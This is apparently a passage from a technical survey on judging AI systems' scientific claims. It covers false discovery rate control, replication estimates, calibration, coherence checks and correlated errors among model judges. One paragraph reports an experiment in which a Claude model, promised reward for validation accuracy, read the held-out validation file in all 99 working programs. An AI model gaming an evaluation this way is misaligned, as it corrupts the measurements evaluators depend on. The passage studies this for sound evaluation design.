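Even a perfect version of Popper would control only the error on each claim. Popper's measured power of about 0.6 and false positive rate of about 0.1 nearly match those of the test in the earlier example with 1,000 hypotheses, where 94% of accepted claims were false. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and warn against acting on Popper's accepted hypotheses as if they were true discoveries. They suggest passing its e-values to e-BH, the e-value version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

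The evaluator ranks the e-values from largest to smallest and multiplies each by its rank. The evaluator then finds the last claim in the ranking whose product is at least N/α, and accepts it and every claim ranked above it.

For 100 hypotheses and a target false discovery rate of 0.1, N/α is 1,000. Suppose the four largest e-values are 1,200, 600, 400 and 90, and the other 96 are all below 10:

| Rank | e-value | Rank × e-value | At least 1,000? |
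|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 | Yes |
| 2 | 600 | 1,200 | Yes |
| 3 | 400 | 1,200 | Yes |
| 4 | 90 | 360 | No |

The evaluator accepts three claims. The fourth claim has nine times the evidence that Popper's rule requires, but that isn't enough in a batch of 100 hypotheses when so few others have strong evidence. The ZAP70 claim, with an e-value of 30.8, would pass in a batch of this size only if the evaluator also accepted at least 32 other claims.

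The proof is short. If the evaluator accepts r claims, each makes up 1/r of the list and has an e-value e of at least N/(αr), so 1/r is at most αe/N. The false share of the list is therefore at most α/N times the sum of the false claims' e-values. There are at most N false claims, and each one's e-value averages at most 1, so the false share averages at most α. The tests of different claims can overlap in any way, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms depend on each other.

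Replacing each e-value with 1/p turns the e-BH rule into the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, but 1/p isn't a valid e-value, because its average under the null hypothesis is infinite. A valid converter gives smaller e-values. With k = 0.5, a single test needs a p-value of about 0.0000016 to reach an e-value of 400, while the Benjamini-Hochberg limit at the same rank is 0.003. Three valid tests of the same claim, each with a p-value of 0.0046, would together also reach 400.

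N must include every hypothesis the agent tested, not just the ones in its report, which is another reason to keep the log outside the agent's control. If the agent tested 1,000 hypotheses instead of 100, the same e-values of 1,200, 600 and 400 are too small, and the evaluator accepts none of the claims.

### DISCO's search for patterns in AI models

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these methods on a search with no answer key. They had agents look for patterns in the behaviour of other AI models. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Another was to find situations in which an image generator draws too many right-handed people.

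The five existing approaches tested first all let a language model decide what counts as a discovery, without a statistical test. Averaged over all tasks, at least 40% of the patterns each approach reported were false. Asking a model to describe its own behaviour was especially unreliable, with 93% of the patterns it reported on the text tasks being false.

Madras and colleagues then retested each reported pattern with new queries and applied e-BH with a 10% target. This brought the average false discovery rate down to around the target, but the number of true discoveries fell by 36%. On the right-handedness task, however, four of the five approaches still had estimated false discovery rates of 17% to 29%, possibly because some hypotheses were too loosely worded to test properly.

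The e-BH procedure loses true discoveries partly because N must be fixed in advance. If a team allows for 200 hypotheses but the agent tests only 50, each accepted claim needs four times as much evidence as it would with N set to 50. The team can't just substitute the actual number afterwards, because the agent may have decided how many hypotheses to test by looking at its e-values. The number would then depend on those e-values, and the proof would no longer hold.

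DISCO, the method Madras and colleagues propose, lets the evaluator use the actual number of hypotheses by restricting what the agent can see and do. The agent that chooses the next hypothesis is told only which broad range each e-value falls in, not its exact value or the outputs behind it. The agent must stop testing a hypothesis after three rounds, or sooner if its e-value reaches 50. These rules weaken the link between the e-values and the number of hypotheses enough for the team to calculate a corrected target.

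On the text tasks, DISCO made an average of 7.1 true discoveries per run, compared with 4.4 for a similar method that had to fix N in advance. On the image tasks, the averages were 6.9 and 4.1. The estimated false discovery rate was about 1% or less for both methods. DISCO's averages include runs of a variant that showed the agent exact e-values but had a weaker guarantee.

A much simpler rule did nearly as well. It accepted each pattern as soon as its own e-value passed 10, as Popper does, and made 7.9 true discoveries on the text tasks and 5.9 on the image tasks, again with an estimated false discovery rate of about 1%. But the same kind of rule exceeded the target false discovery rate in a simulation where real patterns were rare. The rule probably worked on the AI models because the agents were testing hypotheses that were often true, which an evaluator can't count on without knowing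 the base rate.

### Storey's estimator: measuring error by replication

Madras and colleagues estimated how many discoveries were false without having a list of the true ones. They retested each reported pattern with 100 new queries and applied a method that the statistician John Storey published in 2002.

If a claim is false, the p-value from a replication is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it has a 50% chance of being above 0.5. If the claim is true and the replication is large enough, the p-value will almost always be small. The replications with p-values above 0.5 therefore represent about half of the false claims, and doubling their number gives an estimate of the total:

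estimated false share = 2 × (replications with p above 0.5) ÷ (claims replicated)

If an evaluator replicates 40 accepted claims and 3 have p-values above 0.5, the evaluator doubles the 3 and concludes that about 6 of the 40, or 15%, are probably false. The evaluator still doesn't know which ones. For any other cut-off λ, the evaluator divides the number of p-values above λ by 1 − λ.

Madras and colleagues also used a simpler measure that counts a discovery as false if its replication has a p-value above 0.05. That measure wrongly counts a real effect as false when 100 queries are too few to detect it. The two measures mostly agreed on average but differed on some tasks.

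Storey's estimate is very rough for short lists. With seven discoveries, a single p-value above 0.5 raises the estimated false share by 29 percentage points, so the team averaged over many runs. The estimate also covers only errors that a replication can expose. If a pattern appears only with the kind of prompt the agent used, and the replication uses the same kind, the pattern will replicate even though it isn't general. Likewise, if age explains the link between SOD2 and heart scarring, the link will probably reappear in new patients.

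When experiments are costly, an evaluator can replicate a random sample of the claims. If an AI system has produced 1,000 accepted claims, replicating 50 of them might give 10 p-values above 0.5. That would suggest that about 20 of the 50, or 40%, are false. The estimate applies to the other 950 only if the sample is random, since the claims that look easiest to replicate may also be the most likely to be true.

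Cho and colleagues developed a version for e-values that works even when an agent's decisions depend on each other and someone stops the run early. They want to know how many of the agent's decisions were correct, such as how many of its changes to a program made it faster, when only noisy measurements are available. In the simplest case, each decision has one e-value, e, which measures the evidence that the decision was incorrect. One form of the method gives each decision a score of 2 − e, or 0 if e is above 2. In expectation, the average score is at least as high as the true share of correct decisions.

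If four decisions have e-values of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 5, their scores are 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the bound is 75%. Converting the same e-values into p-values and applying Storey's formula gives 150%, which is uninformative because a proportion can't exceed 100%. Cho and colleagues prove that a version of their bound is never worse than Storey's in this simple case. They also derive lower bounds, which are more useful to someone who wants assurance that an agent's decisions were mostly right.

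### When the p-values are wrong

All these procedures begin with a test of a single hypothesis, and their guarantees fail if the agent runs that test badly. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents run such tests correctly, using 425 tasks from published economics and biology papers and from biostatistics teaching materials. Each task gave an agent a question and a dataset, and the agent had to choose a statistical method, calculate a p-value and reach a verdict.

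GPT-5.4 reached the correct verdict 92.9% of the time on the easier tasks, but only 58.3% of the time on the harder ones, which involved more specialised methods or problems in the data. The latter is not much better than a coin toss. It got both the correct verdict and a p-value close to the reference in only 30.5% of attempts. In one task, it identified a few extreme values in tumour data, still used a method that is sensitive to them, and reported a link that wasn't there. A rank-based test found no significant link.

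The p-value scores may be somewhat harsh, because each task had one reference analysis and another defensible method could give a different p-value. GPT-5.4 also dates from March 2026, and current models are considerably stronger.

Miao and colleagues trained a small model, Fisher-R1, on thousands of simulated datasets with known answers, rewarding it mainly for accurate p-values. The larger, 14-billion-parameter version slightly outperformed GPT-5.4 on the hard tasks. It reached the correct verdict on 65.8% of them, and on 33.0% it also gave an accurate p-value. Training therefore helps, but a system that gets the p-value wrong on two-thirds of hard problems can't support a guarantee that assumes valid p-values.

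Sargsyan shows that correctly accounting for many claims doesn't make up for an invalid test. His software evaluated five ideas for improving a program that classifies wines. With a common but invalid test, which treated 30 overlapping portions of the data as independent, three of the ideas had p-values below 0.0001 and passed even LORD's strict thresholds. With a valid test on separate data, all five p-values were between 0.125 and 1, and none passed. E-values wouldn't have helped, because a p-value of 0.00004 converts to an e-value of 79, so that one faulty test would have been enough for a claim to pass Popper's threshold of 10.

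A p-value is also invalid if the agent has already used the test data to develop its method. Sargsyan told Claude Sonnet 4.6 where the validation data were, promised to reward it only for accuracy on them, and told it to load any it could find. All 99 of its working programs read the validation file, whereas with ordinary instructions the model never tried to. None of the 99 programs could read the file when run in an environment that didn't contain it. The computer system therefore has to keep the test data out of the agent's reach, since an agent with a strong incentive may ignore an instruction not to look.

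Before relying on a test, an evaluator can run it on many null datasets. A valid test gives a p-value below 0.05 on at most about 5% of them. In Sargsyan's check, the valid test did so in 4.9% of 4,000 trials, while the invalid one did so 37% of the time.

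## Judging stated confidence when outcomes never arrive

Most AI systems will give a probability for a claim if asked. Suppose Kosmos gave a 90% probability to its claim that SOD2 reduces heart scarring. If nobody ever runs the trial that would settle the question, it is unclear what the 90% means or how anyone could show that it is wrong.

A 90% confidence rating can be read as a statement about calibration, meaning that about nine in ten of the claims the system rates at 90% are true. That statement can be right or wrong even if nobody learns whether a given claim is true. The rating can also be read as a betting price. Someone who is 90% sure of a claim should be willing to pay up to 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true. A ticket on an unsettled claim never pays out, but its price can still be inconsistent with the prices of related tickets.

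Under both readings, an evaluator can partly check stated confidence without knowing the outcome. The evaluator can find out how often the system was right about similar claims that have been settled, test whether its probabilities are consistent with each other, or compare them with those of a better-calibrated source.

### Calibration measures that need the answers

Suppose researchers have determined whether each of 200 claims by a system is true. The system gave 100 of them a probability of 90%, and 70 of those were true. It gave the other 100 a probability of 60%, and 55 of those were true. The gaps between stated probability and observed frequency are 20 and 5 percentage points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of claims in each group, which is 12.5 percentage points, or 0.125. When a system gives many different probabilities,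 testers usually sort the claims by probability into about ten bins and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of claims that were true.

Probabilities can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still not help anyone choose among hypotheses. If 1% of a system's hypotheses are true, for example, giving every hypothesis a probability of 1% results in a perfect ECE of 0. Discrimination is the separate ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. A common measure of it, the AUROC, is the chance that a random true claim gets a higher probability than a random false one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

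The Brier score reflects both qualities. With p for the stated probability and y for the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), the formula is:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A lower score is better. A claim rated at 90% adds 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. The score in the example is 0.25, the same as if the system had answered 50% every time. Its ratings were still informative, because the claims it rated at 90% were true more often than those it rated at 60%. Replacing the 90% ratings with 70% and the 60% ratings with 55% would lower the score to about 0.23.

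The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating one's real belief gives the best expected score. If a forecaster believes that a claim has probability b but states p, the expected score is:

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

Only the first term on the right depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals b. Without the square, the score would be the plain distance between p and y, and it would reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believed 70% would expect a score of 0.42 by stating 70% and a better score of 0.30 by stating 100%. ECE isn't a proper scoring rule either, because a forecaster can get a perfect ECE by stating the base rate every time, whatever they know about individual cases.

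### Borrowing a record from settled claims

These formulas all need y, so the evaluator has to get it from somewhere else. For the SOD2 claim, the evaluator could collect other claims about enzymes and disease that trials have since settled, preferably after the model's training cutoff, and ask the system for a probability on each. If 40 of the 50 claims it rates at 90% were true, the evaluator can read its 90% as roughly 80%. With only 50 claims, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

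Using a system's record on settled claims to judge its confidence in an unsettled one assumes that it is equally well calibrated on both. The unsettled claims are probably harder, and difficulty affects calibration a great deal. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Across all the question sets, the models averaged 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time.

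In one test set, LifeEval, a model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and states the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years. Life tables give the true probability, so testers can make the task harder by narrowing the range. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. They were underconfident when the range was 20 years, with an average confidence of 80.5% and a true probability of 92.0%. Confidence fell as the task got harder, but less than accuracy did. A system judged only on easy questions would therefore look underconfident, and raising its stated confidence to correct for that would make it more overconfident on hard ones.

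The five reasoning models in the study, built to work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the other six, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. Current models are stronger still, but they continue to have trouble judging their own performance. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models taking a graduate economics exam could identify the very hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the rest were barely related to their success.

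### When the base rate or the subject changes

The test closest to the SOD2 case comes from Edison Scientific, the company that makes Kosmos. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) took biological hypotheses that published experiments had tested directly, such as whether a given drug lowers the activity of a given gene in one cancer cell line. For each one, they hid the decisive experiment from the model, showed it up to 16 other results, many from related experiments, and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true.

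Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74. But their Brier scores were no better than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. Both models were underconfident, as the hypotheses were true more often than their stated probabilities implied.

The models look underconfident here, the reverse of the usual pattern, but the test's design may explain some of this. Igoe and colleagues balanced the test so that half of the hypotheses were true. In an ordinary drug screen, most such hypotheses would probably be false, and a model whose confidence reflected that lower rate would look underconfident on a balanced test. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made their rankings worse.

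A system's calibration depends on the population of claims it is tested on, and the odds form from earlier shows how much. Suppose the claims a system rates at 90% are true 90% of the time in a test where half of all claims are true. A 90% rating then has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the system rates claims the same way in a field where 1% of hypotheses are true, a 90% rating raises the odds from 1:99 to only 9:99, so about 8% of the claims it rates at 90% will be true.

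Igoe and colleagues also trained an open model on thousands of these hypotheses, using proper scoring rules. The best version reached a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.82. They then trained a version on two of their three areas of biology and tested it on the third. The model stayed roughly calibrated in the new area, but it no longer reliably gave true hypotheses higher confidence than false ones. On the Brier score, it kept 70% of the fully trained version's performance when the new area was drug responses, but only 26% when it was links between genetic variants and human traits.

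Evidence from other subjects is mixed:

| Source | Where the confidence training or correction came from | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) | Mathematics | Calibration improved on factual questions, even though the model got very few of them right |
| *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) | Easier mathematics problems | Calibration improved on harder ones, but a correction from the harder problems generally made it worse on the easier ones |
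| *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) | Trivia questions | One training method lost its advantage over the others on biomedical questions |
| *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) | Factual recall, logic or mathematics | Gains were inconsistent from one of these to another |

A system's general over- or underconfidence sometimes carries over to unsettled claims, but an evaluator can't count on it. It is safer to choose settled claims that resemble the unsettled one in subject, difficulty and base rate, and to fix the list before seeing the system's probabilities. The evaluator should also report calibration separately for each subject. According to *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), easy subjects dominate a pooled average and hide poor calibration in the hard ones.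 Predicting the results of new experiments seems to be hard, since *SciPredict* (2026) found gaps in both accuracy and calibration when frontier models tried it in the natural sciences.

### How the evaluator asks

A model's stated confidence also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models the same answers, once as the model's own reply and once as something the user had written. The models' average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answers appeared to be their own, depending on how the researchers asked for it. An evaluator can reduce this bias by presenting the claim as someone else's.

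Smaller changes of wording matter too, though less. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and a DeepSeek model 99 trivia questions. The confidence the models gave with each answer separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.96. But when the researchers kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words, between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 80%, so someone acting on every claim above 80% would have acted on a different set. The evaluator should therefore use the same wording for the settled claims as for the unsettled one.

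The answer key needs checking too. When Meyer and colleagues corrected theirs, the two models' measured accuracy rose from 86% and 88% to 91% and 92%. A confident right answer looks like overconfidence when the key is wrong. This could happen often in science, because claims treated as settled may rest on studies that later fail to replicate.

### A trust score from checkable statements

An answer's supporting statements can provide a record if someone can check them. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) built a program that picks out checkable statements in a model's answer, such as a molecular formula or the arrangement of atoms in a crystal. The program tests these statements against reference databases and physical laws, and the share that pass is the answer's trust score.

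They compared this trust score with the models' own confidence on 958 items, using four models that included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The models' average confidence (87%) was close to their accuracy (83%), but their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.139, compared with 0.093 for the trust score. Rescaling the trust score on half of a dataset reduced its ECE on the other half from 0.111 to 0.060, but that half was a different set of items, so the 0.060 isn't directly comparable with the models' 0.139.

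The result is useful but narrow. The trust score predicted whether a model's chemical claims were correct, but Polat and colleagues judged correctness largely with the same databases the program uses for its checks, so some of the agreement is built in. An evaluator with an unsettled claim also needs evidence that checks on the checkable statements predict whether a conclusion nobody can look up is correct.

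Another of their experiments suggests how this can fail. In its 52 tasks, the final answer depended on a fact the program could check, such as a molecule's mass, calculated from its formula. Correcting only the facts didn't help. Accuracy was 83% before and 80% after, a difference that could be due to chance. The program mostly flagged statements that had nothing to do with the answer, as was the case for 203 of the 205 flags the researchers audited. When they extended the check to the calculated result, accuracy rose to 90%.

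An evaluator should count only the statements the conclusion depends on, and treat the final inference separately. Experts who audited Kosmos found its interpretations accurate much less often than its data analysis. A trust score based on the analysis would have made the interpretations look far too reliable.

The check can also be wrong, and a high pass rate means little if the program didn't check most of the statements. The program flagged 116 values as wrong for the band gap, a property that determines how a material conducts electricity, but 107 of them were correct. The models had given experimental values, while the database contained calculated ones that are systematically too low. The program also couldn't read the subscript characters that Claude Haiku 4.5 used in its formulas, so it missed nearly all of that model's errors.

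Even a good trust score only reflects performance on particular kinds of object. Without any correction, the models made no errors on the formulas of well-known compounds but got 58% wrong on recent ones, which are more like a new discovery.

### Testing whether probabilities fit together

Coherence checks use the second reading of "90% sure", as the price of a betting ticket. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, and a claim can't be more probable than something it implies. If a system gives 60% to "SOD2 reduces scarring" and 50% to "SOD2 affects scarring", its answers are incoherent because reducing scarring is one way of affecting it, and a reader can see this without knowing what SOD2 does.

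Suppose an AI gives 70% to a claim and 60% to its negation. A bettor could sell it two tickets, one on the claim for 70 cents and one on the negation for 60 cents, each paying $1 if it wins. The bettor would collect $1.30 and pay out $1, because exactly one ticket wins. Statisticians call this guaranteed profit a Dutch book and have long used its size to measure incoherence.

*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) describes how others have applied the idea to AI. Fluri and colleagues published a set of consistency checks in 2024. Paleka and colleagues built on these in 2025 by measuring how much a trader could gain from contradictions among related forecasts. Forecasters whose contradictions allowed larger gains also tended to have worse Brier scores once the outcomes arrived. This correlation is encouraging, but it comes from forecasts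 that did resolve, and it doesn't show how badly calibrated any particular system must be.

Incoherent probabilities are easy to find. Kato cites an audit of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. When only one of three labels could be right, Jev's probabilities for them added up to 1.14 on average, although they should total no more than 1.

Two small examples show that such a model isn't necessarily miscalibrated by about that much. In the first, a system assesses 100 claims, half of them true. When asked "Is it true?", it answers 100% for every true claim and 0% for every false one. When asked "Is it false?", it answers 50% every time. The two answers never add up to 1, so the system is incoherent on every claim. Yet its answers to each question taken alone are perfectly calibrated, because half of the claims to which it gives a 50% chance of being false are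 false. Kato calls this marginal calibration.

In the other example, a system gives every claim a 90% chance of being true and a 10% chance of being false. It passes every coherence check, but if only one claim in ten is true, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8.

### What a label-free certificate proves

Incoherent answers can show that a system is miscalibrated even when the outcomes are unknown. The evaluator calculates the smallest calibration error that any possible outcomes would allow. Suppose a system is asked how likely each of many claims is to be true and how likely it is to be false, and its answers average 90% and 30%. The real frequencies must add up to 100%, so the averages are 20 points too high in total. The calibration error averaged over the two questions is therefore at least 0.1, whatever the outcomes are. Kato calls such a lower bound a certificate. It doesn't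 show which question's answers are miscalibrated, since either question could account for the whole error.

A system can also have averages that fit together and still be provably miscalibrated. Kato extends the example of the 100 claims to four equally common kinds of answer:

| "Is it true?" | "Is it false?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | 150% |
| 0% | 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 25% | 125% |

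Both columns average 50%, so comparing their averages shows no difference. Outcomes that favor the system could make every 0% and 100% answer right. The "Is it false?" answers of 50% would then be calibrated too, but those of 75% should have been 100%, and those of 25% should have been 0%. The error averaged over both questions and all four rows is 1/16, and Kato proves that no other outcomes would make it smaller.

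The average distance between these answers and the nearest coherent ones is 3/16. The answers prove only that the marginal calibration error is at least 1/16, so reporting it as 3/16 would overstate what they prove by a factor of three. The 3/16 is a valid lower bound on the error under joint calibration, a stricter standard that compares each answer with the frequency among claims that received the same pair of answers.

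Tiny changes in the answers can change the exact bound a lot. In the example of the 100 claims, suppose the system answered "Is it false?" with 49.9% for the false claims and 50.1% for the true ones. The share of false claims would then be 100% at 49.9% and 0% at 50.1%, so the provable error would jump from 0 to about 0.25. Rounding the answers to 50% would return it to 0.

Kato therefore uses a more stable test. Before seeing each new item, a bettor decides how to stake money on the answers, and must give similar probabilities similar stakes. The bettor then assumes the worst outcome for these bets. If the bets still make money on average, the system can't be marginally calibrated. The winnings multiply from one item to the next like the running product of e-values, so an auditor can stop at any time.

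In a preregistered experiment, Kato ran this test on four models that sorted texts by topic in two public datasets. Seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset produced positive certificates, from 0.029 to 0.194, after 170 to 1,580 items. The eighth didn't get past a pilot. Kato also used the correct topics to estimate calibration error, and the certificates were between about half and nine-tenths of that estimate. A simpler test based only on average answers did about as well, so an evaluator could start with that.

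Discovery claims are harder to test than topic labels. The test needs hundreds of claims that resemble independent draws from one source, and a single question with an uncertain answer can never show miscalibration. The auditor also has to get the logical relations between claims right. For example, the probabilities of "SOD2 reduces scarring" and "SOD2 increases scarring" don't have to add up to 100%, because SOD2 may have no effect. An auditor who forgot this could wrongly judge a perfectly calibrated system to be miscalibrated. A certificate of 0 means only that the answers haven't refuted calibration. A positive certificate gives a minimum for the calibration error, which could be much larger.

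Making the answers consistent guarantees a small gain. Changing 70% for a claim and 60% for its negation to 55% and 45%, the nearest pair that adds up to 100%, lowers their combined squared error by 0.045 whether the claim is true or false. But Kato shows that such a repair can increase the marginal calibration error, and the repaired answers will pass every coherence check.

### Correcting a strong model with a better-calibrated one

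Two sources can contradict each other even if each is coherent. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such contradictions to correct a capable but badly calibrated model with a weaker but better calibrated one.

In one example, two models forecast whether investments will double in value. The stronger model gives 10% to half of the investments and 70% to the other half, an average of 40%. The weaker model gives 50% to every investment. It can't distinguish between them, but it is calibrated, so half of them will double. The stronger model's forecasts are therefore 10 percentage points too low on average, although nobody knows which forecasts are furthest off.

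The smallest correction that removes the contradiction is to add 10 points to every forecast, which gives 20% and 80%. The average squared error then falls by 0.01 however the successes divide between the two groups:

| Share that double in the 10% group | Share that double in the 70% group | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.35 | 0.34 |
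| 100% | 0% | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The reason is simple algebra. Raising every forecast by 0.1 changes the average squared error by:

0.01 + 0.2 × (average forecast − share that double) = 0.01 + 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.01

The formula does not depend on how the successes are divided between the groups. In the last row, the stronger model has the two groups exactly reversed, and the correction gives the same 0.01 improvement even though the forecasts remain very poor.

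The correction reduces error only if more than 45% of the investments double, so the weaker model's 50% can be up to 5 points too high before following it does harm. If only 40% double, the stronger model was right on average and the correction adds 0.01 to its error. Kong and colleagues prove more generally that the correction still helps if its gain is larger than a penalty that grows with the weaker model's calibration error.

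Two models are mutually calibrated if a single pattern of outcomes could make both of them calibrated. When the reference model is calibrated, the evaluator can make a correction to the other model that is sure not to hurt and may help if and only if the two are not mutually calibrated. If they are, the comparison gives no reason to change anything, though both may still be wrong. This method differs from scoring models by how well they predict each other, which the next section covers, because the evaluator trusts one of the models from the start.

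For their experiments, Kong and colleagues used three families of open models with about 8 billion parameters. The reference in each family was the base model, which has only learned to predict text. The model to correct was the instruction-tuned version, which developers train further to follow instructions. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the results were:

| Model family | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned and corrected |
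|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 77.2% | 82.5% | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 65.4% | 70.9% | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 |
| Ministral 3 | 75.7% | 80.3% | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 |

The correction hardly changed the tuned models' accuracy, so they remained more accurate than the base models. On a common-sense test, it cut the ECE by 50% to 66%. A dummy reference that gave every option the same probability helped much less, which suggests that the base models contributed real information. The correction worked least well on LLaMA, where another method that also uses no known answers reduced the ECE to 0.045.

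The correction used no known answers, but choosing base models as the reference did rely on them. Kong and colleagues knew that the base models were better calibrated because they had measured calibration on these benchmarks, and they suggest using a small set of questions with known answers when there is doubt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same pattern in six open models, again on multiple-choice questions. Assuming that a base model is also well calibrated about new hypotheses in biology would again mean relying on its record on a different kind of question. Companies that sell closed models also often don't offer the base version.

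The reference can also be a replication sample. In the earlier example, an evaluator retested a random 50 of 1,000 accepted claims and estimated that 40% were false. Giving every claim a 60% probability of being true would then be roughly calibrated, but it wouldn't distinguish true claims from false ones. If the AI system's own probabilities average 90%, they contradict the evaluator's estimate. Lowering each of them by 30 points would cut the average squared error by 0.09 if the estimate is right, and would still help as long as fewer than 75% of the claims are true. The estimate is rough because it comes from doubling the share of replications with p-values above 0.5, which was 20% (10 of 50). With so few replications, that share could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%. Doubling those limits gives between 22% and 66% false, or between 34% and 78% true, so the correction would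 probably help but might not. The estimate also covers only the kinds of claim that the evaluator could have drawn for replication, which excludes any claim about how life on Earth began.

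## Using agreement between models as evidence

The correction at the end of the last section relies on a reference model that the evaluator already trusts. Often the evaluator has no such model, only several whose reliability on the question is unknown. If they all accept the claim, how strongly their agreement supports it depends on how often they would all accept it if it were false.

Suppose 1% of an AI system's hypotheses are true, and each of five models endorses a true hypothesis with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2. One endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. If all five endorse a hypothesis and their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 4⁵ = 1,024, and the odds that it is true rise from 1:99 to 1,024:99, a probability of about 91%. If the five are copies of one model and always give the same verdict, the last four endorsements add no evidence,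 and the odds rise only to 4:99, a probability of about 4%.

Good models will often agree because they are often right. The evaluator needs to know whether a model is more likely to make a mistake when another model has made the same one.

### How often models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Pairs from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the agreement between accurate models, since two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing a mistake when the key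 is wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. With k for the number of judges and r for that correlation, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes the panel is worth:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

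This panel of nine judges is worth 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number of such judges would be worth 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

A correlation of 0.4 does great damage to the opening example. The middle column of this table uses a model of panels from Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, in which some false claims fool most models and others fool almost none:

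| Unanimous endorsements | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.4 | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 14% | 6% | 4% |
| 5 | 91% | 13% | 4% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 21% | 4% |

The true figures could be worse, because correlations between pairs of models can understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), compared with the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. Seventeen is a small count, and the models may have given different wrong answers. With a yes-or-no verdict, though, all models that are wrong give the same answer. If all available models wrongly endorse the same 5% of false claims, the likelihood ratio of a unanimous endorsement can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, however many models the evaluator asks. A unanimous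 endorsement could then raise a claim's probability of being true from 1% to at most 17%.

Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 open models. With one way of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading verdicts it rose slightly. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' false positive rates, that share is:

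p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation r of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. Cutting r to 0.26 lowers that share to 8.2%, while keeping r at 0.36 and halving both false positive rates lowers it to 4.2%. An evaluator who has to choose should usually prefer more accurate models to less correlated ones.

A single endorsement may also have a likelihood ratio much lower than the 4 in the example. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro checked GPT-5.5's answers to 513 very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The answers it accepted were right 59% of the time and the others 31%, which gives its acceptance a likelihood ratio of about 1.7.

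### Getting more out of agreement

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Liu had four models solve problems separately, then used their most common answer to choose among 12 candidate solutions that one of the models had written. On 30 competition maths problems, this picked a correct solution 56.7% of the time, the best possible with those candidates. Taking the majority answer among the 12 candidates was right only 36.7% of the time. On multiple-choice graduate-level science questions, the gain was just 2.6 percentage points.

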